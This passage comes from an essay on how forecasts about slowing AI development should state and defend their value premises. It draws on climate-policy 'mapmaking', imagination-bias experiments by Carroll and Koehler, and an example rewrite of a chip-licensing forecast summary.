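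Their main objection is that learning about the means can change people's minds about the goal. Suppose governments want to keep global warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible, and carbon taxes and subsidies lead farmers to grow huge amounts of fuel crops. Clearing land for these crops may release more greenhouse gases, and food may become more expensive. Governments might then add affordable food to their goals, or reconsider the 2°C limit. An expert who took the goal as fixed would have no reason to ask whether it should change.

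Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore want researchers to work like mapmakers. With the people affected, they would explore several routes, each with its own goal, measures and side effects, and publish the value judgements behind each. For climate change, they could describe three worlds, aiming for 1.5°C, 2°C and 3.5°C of warming. The public and its representatives would choose a route. Once a policy had been in place for some time, researchers would find out what it had done and correct the map.

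This suits the question of slowing AI in one important way, because people disagree about values as well as facts. A small map of a one-year delay to superintelligence, using estimates from earlier sections, might look like this:

| What matters most | Cut in risk that would justify the delay | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Long lives for people now alive | About 0.8 percentage points | A treatment for ageing that doesn't need superintelligence |
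| All future generations | About one in a billion | A real chance that the delay becomes permanent |
| Helping the worst-off first | Depends on whether they would get the new treatments | A binding plan for sharing the benefits |

A reader can use the table without knowing which row the author prefers. Gan similarly reports the risk of catastrophe separately from the value of lost services. The table can also reveal measures that suit people in several rows. Research on ageing, for example, would reduce the harm from a delay for people in the first row and make it easier to accept for people in the second.

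But climate researchers can study existing carbon taxes, whereas no government has ever paused AI. The main disputes about a 2°C climate limit concern costs, side effects and values. People who argue about AI also disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is below 1 per cent or as high as 75 per cent, and a map with a separate route for every estimate would be too complicated to read.

A large environmental assessment takes hundreds of researchers several years. If AI automates its own research as soon as many forecasters now expect, governments will have to make the main decisions before an assessment of that size is ready. Researchers could still do a smaller one on a narrow subject, such as licensing chip factories. They would also have to choose which policy options to include. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's warning that defining the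 alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power", and they would let politicians and other interested groups help to choose, which a single author usually can't do.

The full method is too much work for one author writing one forecast. A table with two or three value judgements and a low and a high estimate of the danger takes an afternoon to make and gives readers most of the benefit.

### Does supposing lead to believing?

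Experiments suggest that it is harder than it sounds for readers to suppose something for the length of a study and then stop. The argument so far has assumed that they can.

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Each group then thought the candidate it had imagined winning was more likely to win than the other group did, although the students had learned nothing new about either man. Carroll's explanation was that people judge an event more likely when they find it easier to picture.

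Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies of this kind and found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. He argued that any task in which people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true is enough to have this effect, even without vivid pictures. While doing so, they see the problem in terms of the hypothesis, judge evidence by how well it fits, and change what information they look for. Other possibilities then seem less likely. In a more recent paper, Tešić and Hahn also report that research consistently shows that explaining an event makes people more confident in it.

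Reading or writing a long feasibility study is a task of this kind. Someone who reads 8,000 words on how a government could slow chip-making, or spends a year writing them, treats a slowdown as real throughout. On Koehler's account, they should come to think a slowdown is more likely than they did before.

It is less certain that they would also think a slowdown more desirable. The election experiments tested beliefs about what would happen, and a student who imagined Ford winning did not necessarily want him to win. But the desirability premise includes factual beliefs, such as whether extra time makes AI safer, and these could become stronger in the same way. Imagining an outcome may also affect behaviour. Gregory and colleagues reported in 1982 that people who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe than people who received an information packet about it.

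None of these experiments used long technical reports or readers who already held strong opinions, so the effect on a legislator or an AI researcher may be much weaker. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely only on a disclaimer on the first page. If Koehler's explanation is right, the remedy is to have readers spend some time supposing the opposite.

### What a careful writer would do

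A writer should state the premise wherever the main conclusion appears, including the title or subtitle, the summary and the closing paragraphs. Many people read only those parts, so they can easily miss a disclaimer several paragraphs in, like gwern's.

Writers should also say whether they believe the premise. Readers will guess anyway, usually from the choice of subject, and they may guess wrong. A writer's beliefs can also influence how they settle doubtful cases, as Douglas showed, so readers need to know which way any mistakes are likely to lean. Weber might have worried that readers would defer to an expert's opinion, but one sentence saying that the opinion is not a result of the study is enough to prevent most of that. "We think a slowdown would probably be good, but we have not tested this" is fine, and so is "We disagree among ourselves".

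A writer who doesn't defend the premise should cite a defence of it and the best criticism. Anyone who wants to act on the conclusion will need support for the premise, but citing only the defence would make the premise look more secure than it is. Someone who rejects the premise can help choose the criticism, because writers tend to pick objections they know how to answer. The two references let readers judge the premise for themselves, though they don't settle who has the burden of proof.

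Conclusions should stay conditional on the assumed premise. A technical study needs an "if" only in text that somebody might quote alone, such as recommendations, slogans and table headings like Bostrom's "Acceptable AI-risk". Putting one in every sentence would make the study unreadable.

Finally, the writer should show what happens to each main conclusion if the premise is false. Some conclusions won't change, so readers who reject the premise can still rely on them. Others will be reversed, and readers can then see how much depends on the premise. This step takes the most work, but it also gets both the writer and readers to spend some time supposing that the premise is false.

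### When is a bare assumption enough?

A writer can assume a premise without defending it when the findings don't depend on it. An engineer who estimates how long a chip factory takes to build, for example, can mention an interest in slowing AI in half a sentence. A writer can also do this when the intended readers already share the premise and the subject is uncontroversial among them, just as doctors who write about treating malaria don't have to argue that malaria is bad.

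In other cases, Rudner's point about evidence also applies to premises. Suppose that acting on a conclusion does good B if the premise is true and harm H if it is false. Acting is then worthwhile only if the reader's confidence in the premise is above H ÷ (H + B). The reader needs to be more than 50 per cent confident if the harm would be as great as the good, and more than 90 per cent confident if it would be nine times as great. In the second case, a writer who recommends acting should give a real argument for the premise or leave the recommendation out.

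By this standard, a plan to fund research on inspecting data centres needs little defence of the desirability premise. The research would take a modest amount of money and would be useful for other agreements even if nobody ever slowed AI. A plan for a permanent worldwide ban needs a full defence, as does a plan to develop superintelligence as fast as possible, because a mistake could lead to many deaths and would be hard to reverse.

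The writer's influence also matters. A student's essay and a report by a company's chief scientist may rest on the same premise, but ministers are much more likely to act on the report, so the premise needs a fuller defence there.

Some readers could misuse a paper whether or not they accept its premise. A study of how to stop chip production might reveal which machines are hardest to replace and how to destroy them. A saboteur doesn't care whether the author favours a slowdown, so no disclaimer would help. The author should leave out such details or show them only to people who protect the factories.

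### A forecast rewritten

Here is the summary of an imaginary forecast, with invented figures:

> Governments still have time to slow AI. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so a licensing scheme is feasible by 2029. It would delay dangerous systems by about two years. Legislators should start drafting it now.

The authors have assumed that a slowdown is desirable, and nothing in the summary tells readers so. A more careful version might read:

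> Governments could probably slow AI by licensing the few factories that make advanced chips. We estimate a 60 per cent chance that a scheme could be working by 2029. It would then delay the most capable systems by one to three years. We have not studied whether this delay would be good. We think it probably would be, but we are less sure of that than of our estimates. Katja Grace argues for slowing AI in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* explains what people now alive could lose by waiting. If the delay would be good, legislators should start drafting the scheme now, because the work will take about two years. If it would do more harm than good, they should not draft it, and they may want more countries to build chip factories so that no government can easily impose a delay later. If only a short pause just before a dangerous system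 would help, licensing factories is the wrong tool because it works too slowly.

Both versions rest on the same technical estimates, but calling the scheme "feasible" in the first version hid a judgment that a 60 per cent chance of success was high enough. A legislator who would lose little if the scheme failed might agree, but one with a single chance to pass a law on AI might want better odds.

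The first version also made part of its argument through the words "window" and "dangerous". People speak of a window when they want to get through it. Philosophers call concepts such as "dangerous" thick because they combine description and judgment. The second version uses "dangerous" only in a sentence that begins with "if".

The new summary is several times as long as the old one, and a newspaper might have room for only one sentence of it. "If governments want to slow AI, licensing chip factories would probably work" is short enough for a headline and still includes the condition.
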